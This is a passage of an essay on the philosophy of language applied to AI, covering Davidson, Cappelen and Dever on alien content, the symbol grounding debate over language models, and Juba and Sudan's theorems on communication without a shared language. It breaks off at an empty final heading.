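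Davidson's method for interpreting an unfamiliar speaker starts from the *principle of charity*, the assumption that the speaker is mostly right. In a passage quoted in Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, the interpreter first notes which conditions she believes hold whenever the speaker accepts a sentence, and assumes that the sentence is true under those conditions. She then allows for errors she can explain, such as a mistake made in poor light. Without some such assumption she could not begin, because if the speaker might be wrong about everything, she could not work out what a sentence means from when the speaker accepts it.

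An interpreter who applies the principle of charity judges whether the robot is right by her own view of the world. If she doesn't know about the ultraviolet marks, she will interpret the beep as "red" and treat the beep at the brown mushroom as a mistake. But charity also gives her a reason to keep looking, since an interpretation that made the robot right every time would be better. Once she discovers the marks, she can reach that interpretation by taking the beep to refer to them.

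In later essays Davidson added *triangulation*. A long chain of causes leads from a rabbit through the light and the eye to the brain, so it isn't obvious which link a thought is about. Davidson's answer is that when two creatures react to the same thing and to each other's reactions, they are thinking about the cause they share, where the two chains meet. For the person and the robot, that cause is the mushroom, not the light on a lens. But the colour and the mark are both on the mushroom, so a shared cause doesn't settle which of them the beep is about. To settle that, the person and the robot would have to react to more mushrooms and correct each other. A program that sorts retinal photographs is a harder case, because the cause people share with it may be only the photograph and not the eye.

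Davidson gave his best-known argument against foreign meanings in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), where he rejected the idea that people with different concepts organise experience so differently that they live in different worlds. He identified a *conceptual scheme* with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another, so two people would have different schemes only if one's language could not be translated into the other's.

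If translation fails completely, anyone who still thinks the foreign noises are a language has to explain why. They might say that the language organises the world. But a language can only organise something that has parts, just as organising a wardrobe means moving the clothes in it, and anyone who could name parts that both languages organise would have the beginnings of a translation. They might instead say that the language fits experience. Davidson held that sentences which fit all possible evidence are simply true, so the foreign sentences would have to be true but untranslatable. He thought that we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. Denson quotes his complaint that we lack "a criterion of languagehood" independent of translation into a familiar idiom.

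Davidson suggested that people who seem to live in different worlds might be "only words apart". If translation fails only in places, the interpreter can use the parts she understands to describe the rest. She then has to decide whether the other speaker has a different concept or a different belief, and Davidson saw no sharp line between the two.

The argument about complete failure needs the premise that nothing counts as a language unless we can interpret it. Without this premise, it shows only that we might never recognise an untranslatable language, not that there couldn't be one. A believer in alien meanings can deny the premise by pointing to evidence other than translation. Suppose two machines exchange signals and can then do things together that neither could do alone, and that swapping one signal for another makes the machines fail in a specific and repeatable way. An observer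 would have good reason to think that the signals carry information before translating any of them.

Davidson could reply that hormones carry information too, and that a language needs sentences that someone holds true. But then the dispute is partly about the word "language". Someone who believes in alien meanings only needs the signals to contain something that people could fail to grasp. Partial translation strengthens this position, because if people can translate most of a machine's terms, and the rest combine with these in regular ways, the rest probably mean something too.

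Denson uses Davidson's argument against M. Beatrice Fazi's suggestion that a language model constructs a self-contained world of its own. Denson argues that people can recognise the model's mistakes only because they understand most of what it writes, so its words must concern the same world as theirs. This is plausible for ordinary text. But Denson also accepts that people interpret this text without supposing that the model believes any of it, while Davidson's procedure starts from what the speaker holds true. Denson thinks the arithmetic inside the model is not language, so translation can neither succeed nor fail there. Denson's argument therefore doesn't cover a machine that sorts things by a feature nobody has a word for.

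### Meanings that no human expression has

Cappelen and Dever (2024) discuss such cases in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. Their example is a community in which people have begun to die younger. A system searches medical records, weather patterns, traffic data and other data, and finds a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known disease, but it might also be something that no expression in our language, however long, describes. In that case, the system's term for it would have *alien content*.

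Here people would at least know that the term sorts things into a category. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a system that makes maps and keeps redesigning its methods. It might adopt an unfamiliar geometry, or mix spatial relations with political ones, until nobody could recognise the results as maps. Familiar words could have alien content too. When a program prints "Lucie is high risk", the sentence need not mean what it would if a bank clerk wrote it.

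Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why radical translation might produce nothing in such cases. First, people might recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently but find that none of their own categories match. Second, the method requires beliefs and desires, rational action or knowledge, and a machine might have none of these. They consider the second reason more important.

It is hard to tell a category that human language cannot express from one that people have not yet worked out. This is because anyone can describe a finite set of cases by listing them, so a failure of translation can only appear in new cases, where the list gives no guidance. In their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss a program that detects stop signs by some structural property of photographs. They think no human mind could grasp this property, and perhaps no human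 language could express it. They then name it "S" and joke that there is now a way to express it. They don't show that the property is beyond human understanding, although this is plausible for a relation among thousands of pixel values.

If a machine has no beliefs, Davidson's method has a problem, but his conclusion could gain support, since he could say that the machine has no meanings for us to miss. Cappelen and Dever therefore need another *metasemantics*, or account of what gives a machine's outputs meaning. Possible sources of meaning include speakers' intentions, a community's conventions, and causal links to things in the world.

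### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever suggest two remedies for cases where no human expression has the same content as an alien one. One is *bridging*, which means finding a human content that is close enough or can serve the same purpose. People might grasp part of an alien content this way, just as a description of a painting captures only some of what the painting shows.

Cappelen and Dever's more interesting examples involve no overlap in content. Some philosophers hold that certain words express a state of mind without describing anything. "Ouch" expresses pain, whereas "I am in pain" reports it. The two differ in content, but someone who hears every "ouch" as a report will respond sensibly most of the time. Cappelen and Dever call this communication*, with an asterisk, because the speaker and hearer don't share content, but the exchange is similar enough to communication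 to be useful.

For the unexplained deaths, "exposed to damp air and over sixty" might be a bridge if it picked out nearly the same people as the system's term. Doctors could act on it, but they would make mistakes about people to whom only one of the two applied, and they might not know which people those were. Bridging therefore gives an approximate translation, and its value depends on how people use it.

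*Integration* means taking the machine's term into our own language. Suppose a red light flashes whenever a system finds a certain feature, and people introduce the word "gloobish" for things with that feature. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways in which the word could depend on the machine:

- In *semantic deference*, the machine is part of the meaning. "Gloobish" is then short for "having whichever feature sets off the machine's red light".
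- In *metasemantic deference*, the machine only determines the meaning. If the feature is in fact P, "gloobish" means P, and the meaning does not mention the machine.

If the system were retrained so that the light flashed for some other feature, Q, then "gloobish" in the semantic sense would apply to things with Q. In the metasemantic sense, it could still mean P, and the machine would then be wrong about which things are gloobish.

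Semantic deference is easy to arrange but, as Cappelen and Dever say, it gives people almost nothing they couldn't get by quoting the machine. It also shows that the working definition of translation is too broad, because "whatever makes the red light flash" applies in exactly the same cases as the signal, yet nobody learns anything from it. A useful translation must let a person judge cases without consulting the machine.

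Metasemantic deference brings the content itself into human language, and people already defer to one another in this way. *Making AI Intelligible* gives the example of "arthritis", which medical experts have fixed to mean an ailment of the joints, even when the word is used by patients who don't know this. If a machine's terms have contents, it could be an expert of the same kind. The book also suggests that a machine someone constantly relies on might count as part of her mind, which would make its concepts hers. But a patient can use "arthritis" correctly while understanding very little about it. Similarly, a person could say "gloobish" and mean P without being able to recognise P or say why it matters.

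People may also be unable to defer to machines in this way. Cappelen and Dever note that deferring may partly involve respecting someone who knows more, and a machine may not know anything. The kind of deference that works between people may also not work with machines. If a machine's terms get their meaning from causal interactions, people could perhaps acquire them by spending time with the machine. But if the terms get their meaning from conventions of trust and truthfulness, acquiring them may be difficult or impossible, since machines may be unable to take part in such conventions.

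### What contents are for

Both remedies require some idea of what the machine means. To keep that idea from being arbitrary, Cappelen and Dever ask what purpose having contents serves. They imagine a man called Alex who claims, based on where the quartz crystals lie in his pet rock, that the rock is saying it's snowing. When told that rocks have no beliefs or conventions, he replies that meaning works differently for rocks.

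They explain what is wrong with this by analogy with a recession. A recession is a decline in economic activity, so creatures without money could have one if their barter slowed down, but not just because they all needed haircuts. Similarly, whatever gives a machine's signals meaning must be able to do what contents do. Among people, contents help to explain actions, assess whether those actions are rational, and pass on information.

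Cappelen and Dever apply this to an imagined system that guides the world economy and whose outputs have no obvious meaning. They suppose that its contents are probabilities assigned to sets of strategies in certain games. This interpretation would be reasonable if it made the best sense of the system as something judged by how well it guides the economy and adjusts itself to do so. The system needs no desires of its own, because its designers gave it a purpose. Cappelen and Dever contrast machines with the intelligent ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which has no obvious goals like ours. People build machines to make distinctions that matter to people, which gives interpreters a starting point.

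This is sensible advice for an interpreter, but two interpretations could make equally good sense of the system's performance, which brings back Quine's problem. Cappelen and Dever also allow for machines so foreign that the usual purposes of content don't apply. They suggest asking what makes those purposes relevant, and asking again at a higher level if that fails.

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund objects that if every level depends on the one above it, the explanation never ends. He prefers one general theory of what gives any expression meaning, with the theories for people and for machines as special cases. This would avoid the regress, though nobody yet has such a theory.

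### How foreign a language could be

Eklund also asks whether the languages that Cappelen and Dever describe are possible, and reserves the word "alien" for differences of structure. A language would be alien in this sense if its sentences were built from something other than names, predicates and the other familiar kinds of expression, or if it described the world without sentences that are true or false. Strange categories alone wouldn't make a language alien. For example, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before it. People might find a language full of such words hard to learn, but the words would still apply to things, as "green" does.

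Eklund warns that differences between languages can be superficial. "Socrates Plato" isn't an English sentence, but a community could put two names side by side to say that their bearers are identical. The sentence would look alien even though its meaning was familiar. Conversely, a machine might write ordinary English whose underlying structure is foreign. Eklund considers this possibility because some linguists think that people learn language with innate abilities specific to it, whereas neural networks use general learning methods. He is doubtful, since a general learner could still acquire the structure of English. But if machines developed their own language, he sees no reason to assume that it would have a human structure.

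Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, mainly because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing. Davidson claimed, for instance, that one can't understand how any sentence works without understanding predication, the kind of combination found in "snow is white". Eklund replies that this claim is based only on familiar languages, and he denies that Davidson's 1974 argument about conceptual schemes supports it. Rebutting opposing arguments is a fair way to defend a possibility, but it doesn't show how likely such a language is.

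### How much meaning people could still share

The arguments allow a good deal of coordination. Quine's linguist could hunt and trade using either of her translation manuals. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever argue that even treating a machine's output simply as evidence, without asking what it means, requires some idea of what the machine responds to. The stop-sign program is useful only if its property S coincides with stop signs in new photographs, and success on the training photographs doesn't guarantee that. Changes invisible to people may cause such a program to misclassify an image. Anyone who relies on a machine's signals without translating them therefore needs evidence that the signals will remain reliable.

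Davidson's argument is strongest against the possibility that translation fails completely, because people would have little reason to call a machine's output a language if no part of it corresponded to anything they could say. The argument is much weaker against partial failure. People might translate most of a machine's terms, bridge some of the others and fail with the rest. Davidson gives no reason why the remaining terms should be unimportant, and in the case of the unexplained deaths, the one term nobody could translate would be the one that mattered.

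A shared rationale is harder to achieve than a shared translation. The visitor to Wittgenstein's strange country can translate what people say without understanding their reasons, and a patient who defers to doctors about "arthritis" can use the word without knowing the doctors' reasons for applying it. Neither case shows that understanding is impossible, because the visitor could stay longer and the patient could study medicine. A machine's reasons might be impossible to understand if they depended on relations too complicated for anyone to learn. Whether they do depends on what humans can learn and on the particular machine, and none of these philosophers claimed to have tested this.

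## Whether a machine's words are about the world people share

Quine's linguist watches the rabbit to work out what "gavagai" means, and the mushroom gatherer watches the mushrooms to work out what the signals mean. Both assume the signals are about something in front of them. A language model that has learned only from text has never encountered a rabbit or a mushroom, so its words may not be about anything. If they aren't, a person who finds meaning in them has supplied it herself, and she and the machine share no meaning.

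### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could have meanings of their own, rather than meanings "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He called this the *symbol grounding problem*. If a learner knew no language and had only a dictionary that defined Chinese words in Chinese, each string of characters she looked up would lead only to more strings. She might learn exactly which strings go together without learning that any of them is about horses.

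John Searle had told a similar story in 1980. As *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) retells it, a person who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese replies by following a rule book. Searle was asking about understanding. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Harnad asked only whether a system's symbols can mean something, regardless of whether the system understands them, and he was hopeful that they could.

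According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad's solution was to base a basic set of symbols on two kinds of sensory representation. "Iconic" representations roughly copy what reaches the senses, and "categorical" ones keep only the features that identify a category. The rest of the language would come from combining these symbols, much as someone who can recognise snow and men can learn "snowman" from a definition. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes a similar view and extends it to muscle memory.

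On this view, a model that also learns from images should be better off than one that learns only from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, because an image inside a system is one more representation, and something still has to make it an image of a horse. They imagine an implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything millions of people perceive and do from birth. A network trained on the recordings to predict the next few seconds would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. But like a language model, it would have learned from other people's dealings with the world. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, which may make the network more capable but doesn't explain what makes any of its states about footballs.

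### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument that language models' words have no connection to the world people share. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and one day cuts the cable and answers both of them itself. It has never seen a coconut, so when it sends the signals for "coconut", it seems to be following a pattern rather than telling anyone anything.

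Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually be detected, for instance when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now often give plausible answers to such questions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story with an octopus that the castaways might never detect. This version keeps the intuition but drops the prediction that the octopus will fail. If the octopus can answer everything, no conversation could show that its messages lack meaning, so the argument depends on a theory of what meaning requires.

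### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, supply such a theory. They deny meaning to language models because the models lack intentions, whereas Bennett did so because they lack feelings. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that what she said was false, even though her listeners had good reason to think "bat" meant a cricket bat. Her intention therefore helps to determine what the word meant.

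They think this holds for all words, because any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and something has to connect the speaker to one of them. The intention needn't be conscious. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal that explains why she said "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing of the kind. It handles numbered fragments of text, and training adjusts it to predict the next fragment. The same design could learn from protein sequences, and nothing inside it would reflect the difference. Suppose a user asks about flying mammals and a chatbot replies that a bat can fly. There is no fact about whether the chatbot means the animal or the club. The user supplies the meaning, as someone might on finding an ant's trail in the shape of a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this *ersatz meaning*. The user picks the animal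 because that reading is relevant to her question and likely to teach her something.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is weak where it claims that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat. That is true only when the word enters the network. Later layers combine each word with its neighbours, so "bat" can produce different activity in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This activity helps explain whether the model goes on to write about the animal or the sport, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye require an implicit intention to explain behaviour. They can still answer that a pattern of numbers isn't about animals just because it differs from another pattern. The disagreement is then about Harnad's question rather than ambiguity.

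### Meaning from the relations between words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) answered Bender and Koller by arguing that much of a word's meaning lies in its *conceptual role*, the part it plays in reasoning. The word "and" is the easiest case. Anyone who accepts "A and B" may infer A and may infer B, and anyone who accepts both may infer "A and B". If a model's use of "and" follows these rules, the theory implies that the word means the same thing in the model's use as in people's.

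Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical switch can follow the same pattern. An AND-gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and 1 may stand for a high voltage or a bright lamp. The pattern concerns propositions only if A and B already do. Coelho Mollo and Millière are willing to accept that conceptual role gives logical words their meaning, but they raise a similar difficulty for words like "horse", because indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent and something else must connect one of them to our world.

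Text does preserve much of the world's structure, though. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) showed the language model GPT-3 some colour words with their screen codes, which are three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. GPT-3 did well at producing codes for colour words outside the examples, so it had apparently learned something about how colours are arranged. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, adds that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by lining up the vectors for two languages, without using translated examples. He takes this as evidence of "weak" reference, a link to some representation of the world rather than to the world itself. He seems right to claim only weak reference, because lining up two systems shows that one may translate the other, but it would not make them about anything if neither already was.

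### Reference by inheritance

People regularly talk about things they have never encountered and know little about. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) use an example like the following, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so Lucy's claim is false, but it is still about Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong. She refers to him because she picked up the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can do the same, since the words in its training text come with a history of meaningful use.

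Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that inheriting a name requires an intention. Saul Kripke, the philosopher who made this account of names famous, said the hearer must intend to use the name as the speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be slight, perhaps only a general intention to be part of the community, and that nobody has clearly shown that a model can't have it.

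Names shared by several people raise a further problem. Cappelen and Dever have suggested that a name used by an AI system refers to the main causal source of the information the system received with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that for "Muhammad" this source is a famous boxer. When a program tells another Muhammad his credit score, the name would then refer to the boxer. The example counts against a rule that gives each name one referent, but a rule that traced each use of a name to its own source could avoid the problem, because here the name came from the customer's file.

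Inheritance plausibly explains how a model's "Peano" or "uranium" could be about Peano or uranium. It doesn't apply to terms with no human history, such as the tag "pattern 12" that the hospital's program created for some of its photographs.

### A history of correction

Coelho Mollo and Millière's own proposal could cover such terms. They call their version of Harnad's question the *vector grounding problem*, because networks compute with vectors instead of symbols. Drawing on theories of how brain states come to represent things, they set two main conditions:

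- The state must carry information about the thing. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it.
- The state must have acquired, through selection or learning, the function of carrying that information.

The second condition makes error possible. Evolution selected certain cells in the visual part of the brain because they respond to edges, so one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene. Smoke can't misrepresent fire, because it wasn't selected to indicate it.

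Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the training text were in touch with the world. For the second, they rely mainly on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training rewards the first model for answers the second scores highly. They argue that if training rewards answers for fitting the facts, the model acquires the function of producing true statements, so a false statement is a failure to perform that function. They don't claim that the model understands anything.

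Søgaard objects that the feedback might change nothing. If a model already gave the best possible answers, training would leave its weights as they were. The model with feedback and the model without it would then be identical, but only the first model's words would refer to anything. He finds this absurd. A defender could accept it, since a piece of paper printed by a mint can be a banknote while an identical piece printed elsewhere is not.

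A more serious difficulty is that the training history alone doesn't seem to settle whether training gives a system the function of saying what is true or of saying what raters accept. Raters reward what they believe, so training for either would have gone the same way wherever the raters made no correction. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the kind of grounding at issue but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

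Other kinds of training may help here. In a post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models have since taken in more than text and more often work inside systems that use tools. Gato, a system from 2022, had already learned from text, images, button presses and the forces at a robot's joints. If a robot is rewarded in training only when it has lifted a cup, its success depends on what happens to the cup rather than on a rater's opinion. There is then a stronger case that the robot's internal states are about cups, because of how it was trained rather than because it has a camera or an arm.

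### Meaning from action

Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, set a stricter test. A solution may neither build meanings into a machine nor let anyone who already has meanings put them in. Human text and human feedback would both fail it. They describe a robot made of two connected machines. The first moves and senses, and each interaction *e* with the surroundings puts it into an internal state *f*(*e*). The second reads that state, less finely, and attaches an arbitrary symbol, so that

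symbol = *g*(*f*(*e*)).

A robot might enter the same state whether it turns left by 15 degrees or 30, and its second machine might use the same symbol for left and right turns. To an observer, the symbol would mean roughly "turning".

The robot's action gives the symbol its first meaning, whatever the goal was. Pairings of state and symbol then become stable if the robot uses them often, and robots whose pairings help them survive leave more successors. Over generations, the robots' tasks therefore influence which distinctions they keep.

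If this is right, machines with different tasks will draw different distinctions, and Taddeo and Floridi warn against assuming "some magic overlap" between a machine's abstractions and ours. They still expect such machines to communicate. In one scenario, three kinds of predator attack a population of robots. Some robots have one symbol for all attacks, while others distinguish the three. When a robot from the first group signals, one from the second hides, survives, and connects the signal with any one of its own three states, so the two robots come to share the symbol but not its meaning.

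The speaker and listener can coordinate without translation here because hiding is the right response to all three predators. If one predator could find hidden robots, the listener would need to know which predator was coming, and the signal doesn't contain that information. So a difference in tasks causes problems only when the listener has to act on a distinction that the speaker's task didn't require.

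Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition exposes a weakness in the proposal. A new symbol is paired with whatever the robot did, even by mistake, so it is hard to see how the symbol could be wrong. Selection might later supply a standard of error, but Taddeo and Floridi offer their evolutionary account only as one possibility and report no test of it.

Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, applies a related idea to language models. He proposes that their tokens stand for practices, such as catching a bus, rather than for things, so the models have no grounding problem. But he grounds practices in what an agent itself does, while a model that learns from text has only descriptions of what people did. He partly concedes this when he attributes a model's advice to put glue on pizza to its never having tasted glue.

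### The same thing, picked out by other features

Wallis also shows how two parties can respond to the same thing in different ways. In an example from Wittgenstein, a builder calls "slab!" and a child brings one. The builder knows a category of brick, while the child may at first have only a sense of which bricks fit its hands in a certain way. A light sensor on a telescope could also switch on a lamp when the first star of the evening appears. An astronomer would take the lit lamp to mean "Venus is there", but the device responds only to light.

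A machine's word can therefore refer to the same thing as ours even if the machine identifies that thing by different features. The hospital's program learned "male" from human-made records, so on the inheritance account, and arguably on the historical one, its "male" is about the patient's sex, even though the program relies on properties of the photograph that clinicians had not noticed. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also connect the same words to the world in different ways, because they perceive and know different things, and have to work to reach a common usage in conversation.

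A word's reference determines what counts as a mistake in using it. If the program calls a woman's eye male because the vessels are long, it is wrong about her sex, and people could not excuse the error by saying that "male" was its word for long vessels. "Pattern 12" has no such standard. The tag might be about the dark area around the disc, or about files likely to contain an error, and people would have to look at how training shaped the tag before they could say when the program had misapplied it.

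People can know what a machine's word refers to and still misjudge how the machine arrived at it. When the knee X-ray networks predicted "drinks beer", the prediction was plausibly about beer, since their training labels came from people's reports, and anyone could check it by asking the patient. But the patient's answer wouldn't show whether the network had relied on the knee itself or on signs of which clinic took the X-ray.

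## Proofs that checkable goals can replace a common language

A simple check, such as asking a patient whether he drinks beer, can sometimes make up for the lack of a common language. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) asked whether two intelligent beings could communicate meaningfully "without any common language or background", and answered with theorems.

Juba and Sudan imagined an extraterrestrial, Alice, who contacts a human, Bob, by radio, but they also had printers in mind. A computer can't use a new printer until someone who knows both machines supplies a driver, a program that converts documents into the printer's format. They wanted to know whether two parties could communicate without help from someone who knows both.

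### Why a conversation needs a goal

Ideally, Bob would translate Alice's messages as an expert in both languages would, but Juba and Sudan thought this was too much to ask. Suppose Bob translates Alice's word for "left" as "right", her word for "clockwise" as "counter-clockwise", and likewise for every such pair. Their conversation could make perfect sense to both of them, and neither would discover the swap without some way to detect it. Juba and Sudan therefore count an exchange as successful if nobody involved could distinguish it from a success. This requires a definition of success, so they asked what Bob wants from the conversation.

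In their first theorem, he wants the answer to a hard problem. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2009), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extended the approach to goals in general. Their model has three parties:

- The *user*, a person or a computer, has a goal.
- The *server* is whatever the user needs help from, such as a printer.
- The *world* is everything else. It comes with a *referee*, a rule that decides from the world's history whether the user has achieved the goal.

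The referee judges only how the messages between user and server affect the world, so the goal stays the same whatever language the server uses. Many of these goals never end, such as printing one page after another forever. The user achieves such a goal if only finitely many pages go wrong.

A server is *helpful*, regardless of its motives, if at least one user strategy would achieve the goal with it from any starting state. For example, a printer is helpful if some computer can print on it. The strategy must work from any starting state because a user who doesn't know the server's language will make mistakes, and those mistakes must not ruin later attempts.

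### How a user can tell that she is failing

Goldreich and colleagues give an example with two printers. The user receives a stream of 0s and 1s to print. One printer prints what it receives, and the other prints each 0 as a 1 and each 1 as a 0. Both are helpful, because a user who knows which printer she has can send the digits as they are or swap them first. But if she doesn't know and never sees the printout, no strategy works with both. If she can see whether each digit came out right, she can succeed with either printer by sending the first digit unchanged and swapping the rest if it comes out wrong.

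*Sensing* is the user's ability to check whether a conversation is bringing her nearer her goal. Formally, it is a verdict V that she computes in each round from what she has seen so far, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". It has to meet two conditions:

- *Safety*: if she is failing to achieve the goal, then V = 0 in infinitely many rounds, with probability 1.
- *Viability*: with a suitable server, V = 0 in only finitely many rounds, again with probability 1. A stronger version requires that, with probability at least 2/3, V = 1 in every round after a known number of rounds.

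Either condition is worthless alone. A verdict that is always "no" is safe, and one that is always "yes" is viable.

### Trying one protocol after another

A *universal user* is a single strategy that achieves the goal with every server in some class. It needs a list of candidate strategies U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, each with its own form of sensing. The list can even include every possible computer program, since a program is a finite string of symbols and one can list such strings in order of length. The universal user then proceeds as follows:

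1. Follow U₁ for a set number of rounds and ignore the verdicts, because earlier events may have left the server in an awkward state.
2. After this grace period, continue with U₁ for as long as the verdict is "yes".
3. At the first "no", switch to U₂ and start again from step 1, then to U₃, and so on down the list.

Safety ensures that a failing strategy eventually gets a "no", so the user can't stay with it forever. Strong viability ensures that she keeps a strategy that suits the server once she reaches it. (If the verdicts can be wrong, she might abandon it by accident, so she returns to earlier candidates in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on.) Since the list contains a suitable strategy, she stops switching after finitely many attempts, and the strategy she ends up with achieves the goal.

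Goldreich and colleagues compare this with the ordinary human habit of trying something and checking the result. The procedure is simple, so most of the difficulty is in finding a check that is both safe and viable.

### Checking answers to problems one cannot solve

Juba and Sudan first tackled a case where checking looks hopeless, in which the user wants an answer that she couldn't work out herself. Their user, Bob, is a computer that can toss coins and must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions are yes-or-no problems in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is *PSPACE-complete* if it belongs to this class and a computer can quickly convert every other problem in the class into it. One example is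 deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the game Hex, on a board of any size. Computer scientists generally believe that no polynomial-time method solves PSPACE-complete problems.

Bob can still check an answer with an *interactive proof*, in which someone with limited computing power asks unpredictable questions of a powerful party they don't trust. The mushroom gatherer could use a similar method if two mushrooms look identical to her but the robot seems able to tell them apart. She repeatedly tosses a coin where the robot can't see it, shows the robot the mushroom chosen by the toss, and notes whether it beeps. From the first response, she learns which mushroom should get a beep. If the robot can't distinguish them, each later response has a one-in-two chance of fitting, so the chance that 20 more all fit is about one in a million. If they do all fit,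 she can be almost certain that the mushrooms differ, without seeing the difference or knowing what it is.

By 1992, computer scientists had proved that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, using algebra. Bob uses these proofs to test his interpretations of Alice. He picks a candidate strategy for talking to her and a possible answer, such as "the first player wins", and starts an interactive proof of that answer. Whenever the proof requires a reply from the powerful party, he converts the question into a Hex position and uses the candidate strategy to ask Alice about it. He can do this conversion because deciding who wins at Hex is PSPACE-complete. He repeats the proof many times and accepts the answer if most runs succeed. Otherwise he tries another candidate or the opposite answer. A strategy that misinterprets Alice is very unlikely to make him accept something false, because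 interactive proofs protect him even against deliberate lies. He limits the time for each attempt and raises the limit later, so no candidate can hold him up indefinitely.

The theorem is that for every PSPACE-complete problem there is a single universal Bob who can solve it with any helpful Alice. Alice is helpful if some polynomial-time Bob could get the right answer from her with probability at least 2/3, whatever messages came before. The universal Bob runs in expected polynomial time, though the polynomial depends on Alice, and his answer is wrong with probability at most 1/3.

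Juba and Sudan also proved a converse. If a problem lies outside PSPACE, every Bob will fail with some helpful Alice, provided that the possible Alices include, for each Alice, every version of her that uses a different, efficiently computable code. Interactive proofs, which are for parties who understand each other but may not trust each other, have the same limit. Juba and Sudan found it striking that Bob, who may trust Alice but doesn't understand her, can solve exactly the same problems that interactive proofs can solve.

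No known machine can solve every PSPACE problem quickly, so this Alice is an idealisation. The 2007 paper also covers a weaker Alice who solves only some cases of a problem whose solutions are easy to check. Bob then looks for two translators, one that puts his question into her terms and one that turns her reply into a solution he can check. This is closer to how people use existing machines, for example when one program writes a mathematical proof and another checks it line by line.

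Goldreich and colleagues proved the general theorem that one universal user can achieve a goal with every server in a class if two conditions hold. First, there must be a list of strategies that contains, for each server in the class, a strategy whose sensing is strongly viable with that server and safe with every server in the class. Second, the user must be able to compute the sensing and grace period for each strategy on the list. The theorem covers any goal for which success means failing only finitely many times, from printing pages to deciding each morning whether to take an umbrella. If the user gets direct feedback from the world on how she is doing, that feedback provides the sensing, and the servers need only be helpful.

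### The price of a missing password

The universal user may have to try a great many candidates. Goldreich and colleagues show that this is sometimes unavoidable, using servers that require a password. Such a server doesn't respond unless the user's message begins with a particular string of bits. It is still helpful, because a user who knows the string can achieve her goal. A user who doesn't know it has to guess, and each wrong guess rules out only that string.

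With a 20-bit password there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities. If every password is equally likely and the user tries each one once, the expected number of attempts is

(2²⁰ + 1) / 2 = 524,288.5.

At one attempt per second, that takes about six days. Each additional bit doubles the time, so a 40-bit password would take more than 17,000 years on average. Someone who knew the password could have told her the 20 bits in a moment, just as a printer driver supplies a computer with the commands for a printer.

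No strategy can avoid this. For a random password of ℓ bits, the chance that a user guesses it within the first 2^(ℓ−1) rounds is at most one half. If every round without the server's help counts as an error, the expected number of errors is therefore at least 2^(ℓ−2), or 262,144 for 20 bits. The theorem gives a lower bound of 2^((ℓ−3)/2), or about 362 errors for 20 bits, because it also covers referees that can postpone their decisions, but this smaller number still grows exponentially with the length of the password.

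Bob has the same problem with Alice. His running time can grow exponentially with the length of the shortest program that could use her help. For any particular Alice this length is fixed, so his running time still counts as polynomial in the length of the question, but the constant factor may be extremely large. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (2011), a revised version of their work, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan write that they don't recommend implementing their solutions, which were meant to show what is possible and under which conditions.

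### Compatible beliefs

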